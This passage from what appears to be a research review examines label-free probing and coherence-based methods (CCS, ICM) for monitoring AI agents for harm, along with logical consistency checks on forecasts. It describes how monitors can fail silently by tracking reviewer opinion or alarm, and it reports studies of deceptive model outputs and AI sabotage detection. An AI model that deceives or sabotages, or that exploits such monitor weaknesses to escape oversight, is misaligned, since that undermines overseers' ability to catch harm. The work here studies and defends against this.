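Grouping restored much of the accuracy lost to the added words, and it helped CCS in the test with Alice's opinion. It made almost no difference in the last two tests, which used the same claims with different instructions. Accuracy rose when the prompt attributed the answers to a professor who avoids common myths, with or without grouping. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from what it would attribute to a character.

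They also found the distractions somewhat weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion. They could not reproduce the experiment with her dislike of companies on any of the three models they tried. Existing probes may fail less often than the first experiments suggested, but the proof still holds.

Subtracting averages can also remove the feature the developer wants. Suppose the right answer to "Is this action harmful?" is "No" for every action in the training set. Then every "Yes" text is false and every "No" text is true, so normalisation removes the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words. The original method has this problem with any log that contains no harmful actions, a case Canavan and colleagues included in their 2026 stress tests. Grouping can cause the same problem even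 in a mixed log, if all the harmful actions fall into one group.

### Ranking several features at once

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) re-examined why CCS needs the confidence term. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b using three sets of simple factual statements. Full CCS was right 99–100% of the time. Accuracy was still 96–100% without the consistency term, but it fell to 64–70% without the confidence term. Using other means to stop the probe from always answering 50% did not restore the lost accuracy, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that answer.

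The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Suppose the probe's weighted sums for the two texts in a pair, before it converts them to probabilities, are 2 and −1.8 along one direction and 0.02 and 0.03 along another. The first direction clearly separates the texts, and the second barely responds to them. But the second has the lower consistency loss, because both of its probabilities are close to 0.5 and so add up to almost exactly 1.

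Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to the size of the values. If a direction gives the two texts the values a and b, one version of their score for a single pair is

(a + b)² / (a² + b²).

The score is 0 when the values are exactly opposite and 2 when they are equal. It is about 0.006 for the first direction and 1.9 for the second. The score for a whole dataset uses the same fraction, with the numerator and denominator each summed over all the pairs. Finding the direction with the lowest score is then an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation with an exact solution.

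Unlike CCS, the new method does not depend on a random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts. The two versions of the new method reached 82% and 73%. Where CCS was already reliable, they matched its accuracy almost exactly.

The calculation also returns a ranked list of directions, each with a score. If one score stands out, the pairs probably differ in a single feature, but if several do, the pairs differ in more than one way and the top direction may be the wrong one. This happened with COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. The top direction predicted the right answer 53% of the time, and the second did so 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme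 values on the top direction and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones.

A developer could use such a list to find out that a harm probe has several possible meanings, but would still need outside information to choose between them. Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to interpret the first direction and use labels to measure the accuracy of the second.

### Harm, disapproval and alarm

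*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applied CCS to harmful content. It paired harmful statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with safe ones on the same topic. The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of models with at least two billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" made the measures of consistency much worse in the larger models, which suggests that the probes had responded to the meaning of the negation.

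Those measures can't distinguish a model that accepts the safe statements from one that accepts the harmful statements. In a made-up example from the paper, the first has a "contradiction index" of 0.17 and the second has 0.20, so both count as highly consistent. Many of the harmful statements are also false, and most people would disapprove of them, so a probe could separate the pairs by truth or approval rather than harmfulness.

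A monitor for AI agents would face the same problem. The table gives four invented actions and the correct answers to three questions about each.

| Action | Is it harmful? | Would a reviewer call it harmful? | Does it sound alarming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the files in a folder | No | No | No |
| Deletes the customer database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kills a frozen process | No | No | Yes |
| Hides a security hole in a routine update | Yes | No | No |

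Whether an action is harmful, whether a reviewer would call it harmful, and whether it sounds alarming are all yes-or-no questions, so a statement and its negation get opposite answers for each. A probe that confidently gave the answers in any one column would have a CCS loss of zero, as would a probe that gave the opposite answers, which makes six candidates. If the training data contained only the first two actions, we could not tell even with labels which of the three questions a probe was answering.

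### What could tell them apart

More logical rules would help rule out probes that measure how alarming a statement sounds instead of whether it is true. For example, "the agent deleted the logs to hide a theft" can't be more probable than "the agent deleted the logs", because it makes the same claim and adds a motive. But it sounds more alarming, so a probe that measured alarm would often break this rule. Varied negations also help, by making it harder for a probe to rely on the word "not". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) negates "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" with statements such as "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon".

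Rules of this kind are much less useful for ruling out a reviewer's opinion, because a careful reviewer's beliefs also obey the rules of logic, even when wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to limit future label-free methods too, because representing what different people believe helps language models predict text. Burns had suggested that only a few features in a model would resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since a model may represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

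Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating what people in a past era believed from what they rejected was nearly at right angles to the direction found by a truth probe. It also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a text is. If harm and a reviewer's opinion also have separate directions, a developer could choose between them using examples where the two give different answers.

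In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) show how much such examples can help. They tested existing probes, most of them trained on labelled data, on language models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the harder version of the test, each probe had to rank true answers above the character's false ones when both came after the same instruction to play the character. On Llama 3.3 70B, these probes had AUROCs between 0.325 and 0.901.

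The researchers suspected that many of these probes measured whether an answer followed instructions, since a model trained to be honest usually follows instructions too. They wrote questions for which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. All but one of the existing probes scored below 0.4 on these questions, and that one ranked answers backwards in some of the other tests.

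They then trained a new probe on labelled facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The training data included questions the model was told to answer incorrectly, so that the true answer and the obedient answer differed. The new probe scored 0.976 on the role-playing test and 1.0 on the formatting test. The second result is less surprising because the researchers had designed the training data to remove that confusion. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests but scored 0.171 on the role-playing test.

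These results suggest that a harm probe needs labels on the right cases more than it needs many labels. In the table of four actions, harm and alarm differ for the frozen process. Harm and a reviewer's opinion differ only for the hidden security hole, and a reviewer asked to label it would answer "No". More labels from the same reviewer would make the probe better at predicting that reviewer's answers.

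Developers can get around this by planting the security hole themselves, so that they know the update is harmful whether or not a reviewer notices. A few dozen such cases might be enough to choose from a short list of candidate directions, and none would have to be a catastrophe. The developers would then be relying on easy-to-hard generalization, the hope that a direction chosen with planted bugs also separates harm from opinion when nobody can stage the harm.

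## Detecting malicious commands after training only on safe ones

Canavan and colleagues tested whether a label-free method can learn to recognise harm by training on a log that contains none. They trained several methods on safe sequences of computer commands, then checked whether the methods could tell safe sequences from malicious ones. Most did poorly, which was disappointing because label-free training had recently done very well on ordinary benchmarks.

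### Labels that predict one another

Much of the optimism came from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM takes a set of unlabelled examples and a pretrained language model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can guess each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is

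U = α · Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The researchers started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

They illustrate the score with four statements: "lying is more harmless than honesty", "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and the reverse of each. Only one statement in each pair can be true. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, both choices fit the usual idea of harmlessness, so the model can easily predict one from the other. Labels that favoured honesty and hacking would not contradict each other either, but they would be harder for the model to predict.

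Labels that marked lying and hacking as harmless would also follow a single pattern, but they score lower because the model has already learned what "harmless" means. The wording of the question therefore determines which group of examples ICM labels harmless, whereas Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) separates examples into two groups without determining which is which.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

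1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds more likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent ways of labelling the two and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls, accept it only with some probability, which is lower for bigger drops and later in the search.
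5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Step 3 is necessary because the penalty for contradictions can be too weak. Suppose the model gives each of the four sensible labels a probability of 0.9. With α = 50, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If every statement is labelled "true" instead, the labels may be easier to predict, say with a probability of 0.95 each, and the first part of the score is then about −10. The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so the two contradictions subtract only 4 points. The total is about −14, so the useless labelling scores higher than the sensible one.

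### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and on labels from other sources. The tasks were to check solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), spot common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy on test questions. The "supplied labels" are the correct answers, except for Alpaca, where each came from one human annotator.

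| Task | Supplied labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Blog authors | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | not tested |

ICM nearly matched the correct answers, and on Alpaca it did better than the human annotators' labels. People guessed the blog authors correctly only about 60% of the time, so on that task ICM brought out an ability that its human supervisors lacked. A monitor for harms that reviewers overlook would ideally do the same.

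The labels' consistency with one another seems to matter as well as their accuracy. When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the models did worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeats this comparison on two sets of opinion-survey questions and reports a gap of about eight percentage points on each. This could help or hurt a harm monitor, because a reviewer's mistaken view of what is dangerous can also be consistent.

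ICM can only bring out a concept that is already salient to the pretrained model, meaning one the model would readily use to sort the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Pretraining probably covered enough theft and sabotage for a model to recognise many cases, but the model couldn't work out from unlabelled logs that one company forbids its agents to touch a particular folder.

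The contradiction rule may also help little with a log of commands. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, but all the command sequences in a log can be safe. The rule would let ICM label every sequence "safe", and on a harmless log those labels would be correct. Developers could instead ask the model which of two sequences is more suspicious. The model would then have to rank them, but if all the sequences were safe, the ranking would depend on whatever harmless features made some look odd.

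### Trouble repeating the result

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (early 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues described an attempt to reproduce ICM using the published code. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then fell to 60%.

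Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would require knowing the correct answers, so Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report the peak accuracy.

They also found that much simpler methods could get close to training on correct answers. In one, called bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and uses them to label more. Another method removes contradictions from the model's first guesses and trains on the result. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label did almost as well as showing it correctly labelled ones. These benchmarks may therefore be too easy to show what ICM adds.

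The simple methods also stopped improving sooner. Training on more than ten times as many examples raised accuracy by about ten percentage points when the labels were correct. Most of the label-free methods either did not improve or fell to about 50–55% accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM at that size, partly because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of examples.

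### Coherence as a short description

Why would labels that predict one another also be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, answer this with a theory about short descriptions. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. A set with a probability of 1/8 has a coherence of −3, and an efficient code based on the model could describe it in 3 bits. The most coherent answers are therefore the ones with the shortest description.

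In their example about sauces, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and no one puts it on only one of them. Another 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, and three other combinations account for 17.5% each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair. Its negative log probability is 1.74 bits, compared with 2.51 bits for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

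ICM is a close variant of this. It predicts each answer from all the others, while χ uses only the earlier ones. The theorems are about χ, so they don't apply exactly to ICM.

One theorem limits how far a set of answers can do worse overall than it does on a labelled sample. If the answers take L bits to describe and N labelled questions come at random from the full set, then with probability 1 − δ the two accuracies differ by at most

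√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

For L = 50, N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is 23 percentage points. With 100,000 labelled questions it falls to about 2.3 points, and with none there is no bound. A second theorem shows that, among methods that prefer short descriptions, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that produced the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that in practice this means a pretrained language model.

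The theory assumes that such a model is available, that some labelled examples exist, and that the order of the examples makes no difference to the model, which is only approximately true. The researchers stress that the second theorem's guarantee is about a lower bound and that they have not compared their method with rival ones. They conjecture that coherence is enough without any labelled examples, but support this only with an informal argument. They argue that the supervision comes from the pretraining text, which makes the pretrained model itself an anchor.

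The theory is less reassuring for rare harms because it measures accuracy over all questions equally. When malicious cases are very rare, labelling everything "safe" looks almost perfect, as it does with the Brier score, so a margin of 2.3 points doesn't show how well the monitor detects malicious cases.

Coherence also favours the single most probable set of answers. Suppose a model gives each of 100 sequences an independent 5% chance of being malicious. The expected number of malicious sequences is about five, but the most probable set of labels is still "all safe", because each sequence is more likely to be safe than malicious. The chance that this set is right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A monitor trained on these labels would learn that the risk is zero.

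Qiu and colleagues also ran a small experiment relevant to monitoring. A weak model with 0.6 billion parameters judged GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related maths problems. Some solutions were honest, and others were written in response to prompts asking for convincing but incorrect work. When the weak model judged each solution separately, it gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did, and a score based on this predictability separated the two kinds much better. The researchers caution that deception written on request may differ from deception that arises naturally.

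### Training on safe commands

Canavan and colleagues used 3,438 command sequences, each labelled safe or malicious. They kept a fifth for testing, taken from different tasks than the rest. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the label-free methods had no information about which sequences were safe. The researchers tried each method on the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

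Some methods prompted the model to say whether a sequence was suspicious, giving it no examples, randomly labelled examples, or examples labelled by bootstrapping. The researchers used bootstrapping instead of ICM because the two had produced similarly accurate labels and bootstrapping took far less compute. Other methods used label-free probes, including CCS and the method that finds the main direction of variation.

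They also tried easy-to-hard generalization, training a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applying it unchanged to the commands. Finally, they tested hybrids. In one, they trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the number statements. In others, they combined the votes of 128 or 256 probes.

None of the label-free methods or hybrids had an AUROC above 0.75 when the training set was 99% or 100% safe. The probe trained on numbers reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS had reached 0.75 with the smaller model when the training set was balanced.

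These differences in AUROC may matter more in practice than they seem to. Suppose the scores for safe and malicious sequences both follow bell curves of the same width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of safe sequences. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.67 would then catch about 4% of malicious sequences, compared with about 9% at 0.75 and about 23% at 0.87.

The results for the label-free probes also somewhat overstate how well they would do without labels, because the researchers used labels to choose each probe's sign. With the wrong sign, an AUROC of 0.75 would become 0.25. They also read the activations from the layer where CCS did best on the maths problems, which they needed labels to identify.

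The number probe was trained on statements labelled true or false, not on commands, so it avoided the sign problem and was unaffected by the lack of malicious sequences. Its score of 0.87 is the best evidence here that labels from a harmless task can help detect a harmful act. However, part of the outside information came from the prompt, which described what to treat as suspicious. With only two models to compare, it is hard to say whether the probe did better on the larger one because of its size.

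### Why a one-sided training set causes trouble

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* raised this problem in 2023. All the experiments in the original CCS paper used training sets with balanced answers. Someone has to know the answers to balance them, so a method that depends on balanced sets is not really free of labels.

As noted earlier, subtracting the averages can remove the difference between true and false texts when every training answer is the same. A simple calculation shows how little remains even when 1% of the sequences are malicious. Suppose one direction in the model's activations has the value +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and a share q of the training sequences is malicious. The text that answers "Yes" to "Is this suspicious?" is true for those sequences and false for the rest, so its average value is 2q − 1. After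 the subtraction, the values become 2 − 2q for malicious sequences and −2q for safe ones:

| Malicious share | Value for malicious | Value for safe | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1.98 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0% | none in training | 0 | 0 |

A malicious sequence would still stand out along this direction during testing, but training is unlikely to find the direction. Both CCS and the main-direction method favour directions with a lot of variation, and safe sequences hardly vary along this one. The methods are likely to pick up something that does vary among safe sequences instead, such as their length.

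But a result on the maths problems goes against this explanation. CCS and the main-direction method did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but much worse when trained only on correct ones. According to the calculation, the two unbalanced sets should have been equally bad.

Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising and do not explain it. One possible explanation is that wrong solutions range from nearly right to absurd, so the model's estimate of their correctness still varies, while correct solutions look more alike. If so, a probe could learn quite a lot from a log of bad behaviour. But a developer with a clean log has something closer to a set of only correct solutions.

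Results were already weak on the balanced set, so imbalance can't be the whole problem with the commands either. The post *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes the weak results partly to distracting features such as answer length. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would do little to separate them.

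### When something else stands out more than the truth

Canavan and colleagues tested such distractions separately. In one test, they gave the model a maths problem with one right and one wrong solution, and added that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random. This cue, a test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever someone has said), lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and changing its tense usually by less than two. Laurito and colleagues' method of normalising similar questions together, which had helped with added words in earlier tests, did not noticeably reduce the effect of the professor cue.

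The next test used real political statements, whose accuracy was unrelated to whether they leaned left or right. When the researchers asked which statements were left-wing, every method mostly sorted them by political leaning. When they asked which were factually correct, every method except the ensembles built from main directions of variation still sorted them by political leaning. Similarly, when the researchers asked which comments from news sites were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting sorted them by toxicity about as much as by explicitness, or more.

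This suggests that wording a harm monitor's question carefully may not be enough to stop a method from sorting actions by how alarming they sound.

The researchers also tested the methods on questions that have no factual answer, by mixing political opinions with maths solutions. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling ones to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share could be close to 100% if the opinions all had the same middling score, and would be 50% if the two groups had identical spreads.

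Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS learned to tell maths from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture is unrealistic and that the large difference between the two kinds of text helped cause CCS's failure. Still, a harm monitor will often face questions that the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether a half-finished plan is dangerous. If it answers them confidently, developers could skip a human review that is needed.

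### Failing without anyone noticing

When a method trained on labels fails, a developer can usually find out by testing it on labelled examples. Label-free methods are most useful where no such examples exist, so their failures may stay hidden. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure, and give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If it did not work, its developers might find out only after something had gone badly wrong.

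When ICM collapsed on Alpaca, a developer without the answers could not have known that about half the labels were wrong. Good performance on another task would be a weak check. The number probe worked on the larger model but did poorly on the smaller one, and it took labelled malicious sequences to see the difference.

As a partial remedy for imbalance, Canavan and colleagues suggest using a rough classifier to guess the labels and then picking a more balanced training set. They point out that the classifier could be misled by the same distractions. The remedy also can't balance a log that contains no malicious sequences. They recommend testing label-free methods on data with realistic difficulties, but acknowledge that real tasks may bring problems nobody has thought to include.

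### Making the missing examples

Other researchers have tried to produce the missing examples. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector for errors in the work of AI agents. The detector's training data includes normal runs and faulty versions of them, made by altering a good run and then completing it. This lets the developers get labels without waiting for real failures, but it covers only the kinds of errors they thought to create.

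A few labelled examples of bad behaviour can make a large log of harmless behaviour more useful. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. When they had very few positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two groups equal in size. Imbalance therefore seems much less harmful when the examples are labelled.

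*Telling FIBS* (October 2026), a paper on detecting sabotage by AI models, suggests that more labels would help further. It trained probes on three large models using 28 families of examples, half honest and half deceptive. Increasing the training set from about 39,000 examples to 153,000 improved AUROC in all 12 comparisons, and the gain was statistically clear in nine. These probes learned from tens of thousands of deceptive examples, but there are no examples of an unprecedented catastrophe to train on.

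## Checking probability forecasts against the rules of logic

Forecasts of distant events are as hard to score as estimates of unprecedented harm. If a language model gives a 20% chance that something will happen by 2040, it may be years before anyone can score the answer. But researchers can ask the model related questions today and check whether its answers obey the rules of probability.

### Finding mistakes without the right answer

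*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checking a model's answers against the rules of logic as a way to test it on questions that people can't answer. Suppose a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. The team can't win the World Cup without getting past the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

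The researchers first tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. If the board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it makes no difference to the game. The engine's evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, still differed by more than 0.5 between equivalent boards in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. When the researchers searched for failures deliberately, they found up to nine times as many. They warn that a model can pass such checks and still make mistakes.

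GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. In 10.9% of pairs, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. This cut the share of these errors to 2.9%, but the share of large disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The researchers treat this as a small piece of evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency does not fix the others.

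### Rules for related forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules. Write F(A) for the probability that a forecaster gives to A, and F(B | A) for the probability it gives to B if A happens. The negation rule is the one from the start of the report, F(A) + F(not A) = 1. Three others matter most for estimating harm:

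- **Consequence.** If A cannot happen without B, then F(A) ≤ F(B).
- **Conditional probability.** F(A) · F(B | A) = F(A and B).
- **Expected evidence.** F(B) = F(B | A) · F(A) + F(B | not A) · (1 − F(A)).

Let A be "the agent obtains an administrator's password" and B be "the agent deletes the backups". Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.2, and B a probability of 0.3 if A happens and 0.05 if it doesn't. It must then give "A and B" a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and B a probability of 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.10.

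Always answering 50% breaks the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a monitor that gives every harm a probability of 0 can still satisfy all of these rules.

Questions for a harm monitor also need careful wording, because the monitor's forecasts can change what happens. If developers stop every run that a monitor flags, the predicted harm does not occur. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks do not account for predictions that affect their own outcomes. A developer would have to ask the monitor how likely the harm is if nobody intervenes.

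### The arbitrage measure

Paleka and colleagues compare violations of different rules by calculating how much money a bettor could be sure of making from the forecasts. They treat each forecast as a price that the bettor can change. A bettor who moves the price of an event from q to p gains ln p − ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" a probability of 0.6. The bettor does best by moving the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to 1:

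| Outcome | Bet on A | Bet on "not A" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | −0.1065 | +0.1166 | +0.010 |
| A does not happen | +0.0962 | −0.0861 | +0.010 |

The bettor makes about 0.010 either way, or one cent if the unit is a dollar. For the negation rule, the general formula is

profit = −2 ln(√(F(A) · (1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A)) · F(not A))).

Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a violation if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit in this example. The logarithms make the measure stricter for probabilities near 0 and 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but that pair gives a profit of 0.057.

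Even so, the threshold is lenient for rare harms. Suppose a monitor gives "this run will cause a catastrophe" a probability of 0.001 and "this run will not cause a catastrophe" a probability of 0.989. The second answer implies a 0.011 probability of catastrophe, 11 times the probability in the first. The pair would still pass, because the guaranteed profit is only about 0.005.

The profit also equals the guaranteed improvement from correcting the forecasts, because the bettor's payments are differences in logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. Replacing 0.5 and 0.6 with 0.449 and 0.551 improves the total score of the two forecasts by 0.010, whatever happens. If the forecasts are already consistent, the guaranteed improvement is zero, however inaccurate they are.

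Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, builds on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a finite set of forecasts gives a bettor no guaranteed profit if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. If a set of forecasts passes this test, no other check based on logic alone can give a reason to reject it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is perfectly consistent but certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%.

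### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether models with less consistent forecasts also had worse Brier scores. They used one set of questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another that they generated from news articles. In the table, a correlation near 1 means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
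|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. The negation check was misleading on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be more accurate. This may be because a forecaster can satisfy the negation rule by staying close to 50%, while the conditional rule forces it to give different answers to different questions.

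The correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, built on models from 2024, and the researchers left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. Better models may also be both more accurate and more consistent. To see how far general ability might explain the results, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These correlations were 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, though with so few forecasters the difference may be partly luck.

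Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. For each stock, they gave the model the previous 60 days of daily returns and asked 14 questions, each in a separate session, about the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee from the answers. By this measure, the pair 0.5 and 0.6 gives a profit of five cents.

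The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, about 100 times as much. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could have affected their accuracy. Next-day stock returns are also an unusual subject, since even a very good forecaster can't predict them much better than by using past frequencies.

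Consistency also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 in one session, almost all of its inconsistency disappeared. It became less consistent when the prompt named the company and included a recent headline, although this information could have helped it forecast. It also became less consistent when the user mentioned a "gut" estimate of around 70%. A different prompt could therefore make a harm monitor look more or less consistent without any change in its information about the danger.

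The checks work on forecasts of events whose outcomes are not yet known. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, and found three to four times as much inconsistency as for the next day. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that will not resolve until 2028. A developer could run similar checks on a harm monitor today and treat the failures as errors to investigate.

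### Correcting the forecasts

If inconsistent models tend to forecast worse, making their answers consistent might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a method called ArbitrageForecaster:

1. Take a question and write the related questions that a rule needs. For the negation rule, this is just the opposite question.
2. Ask a language model for a probability for each one separately.
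3. Calculate the consistent prices that give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit.
4. Return the new price of the original question as the corrected forecast.

If the model's forecast is 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for its opposite, the method returns 0.449. The researchers applied it to GPT-4o-mini for up to four rounds. The table shows the results on the news questions after four rounds of correction with the negation rule or the expected-evidence rule. Every row except the last gives the average guaranteed profit, and lower is better in every row.

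| Measure | Uncorrected | Negation rule | Expected-evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Conditional probability | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.173 |

Correcting the forecasts with the negation rule removed most negation errors, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to A, 0.5 to B if A happens, and 0.2 to "A and B". These answers satisfy the conditional rule because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the model also assigns 0.5 to "not both A and B", the negation correction raises "A and B" to 0.33. If the other two answers stay the same, the three forecasts now break the conditional rule.

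The guaranteed improvement is in the total logarithmic score of a question and its opposite, whereas the Brier score in the table covers only the original question, so the loss of accuracy does not contradict the guarantee. GPT-4o-mini was probably worse at the opposite questions, so combining the two answers made the original forecast worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, a newer model, was also worse at the opposite questions, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the originals.

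The expected-evidence correction worked better, reducing the average violation of all ten rules and improving the Brier score by about 6%. However, the share of negation pairs above the 0.01 threshold rose from 43% to 53%. Each round adds three more answers from the model, so some of the improvement may come from averaging several guesses. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts of the same question, without any consistency rule, improved the Brier score by 6.6%.

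Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting forecasts with one rule does not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. They tested only a few versions because the method is expensive. Applying all ten rules takes 49 calls to a language model per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini.

### Training on what happened

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus, all with known answers. The training rewarded accuracy and calibration but not consistency.

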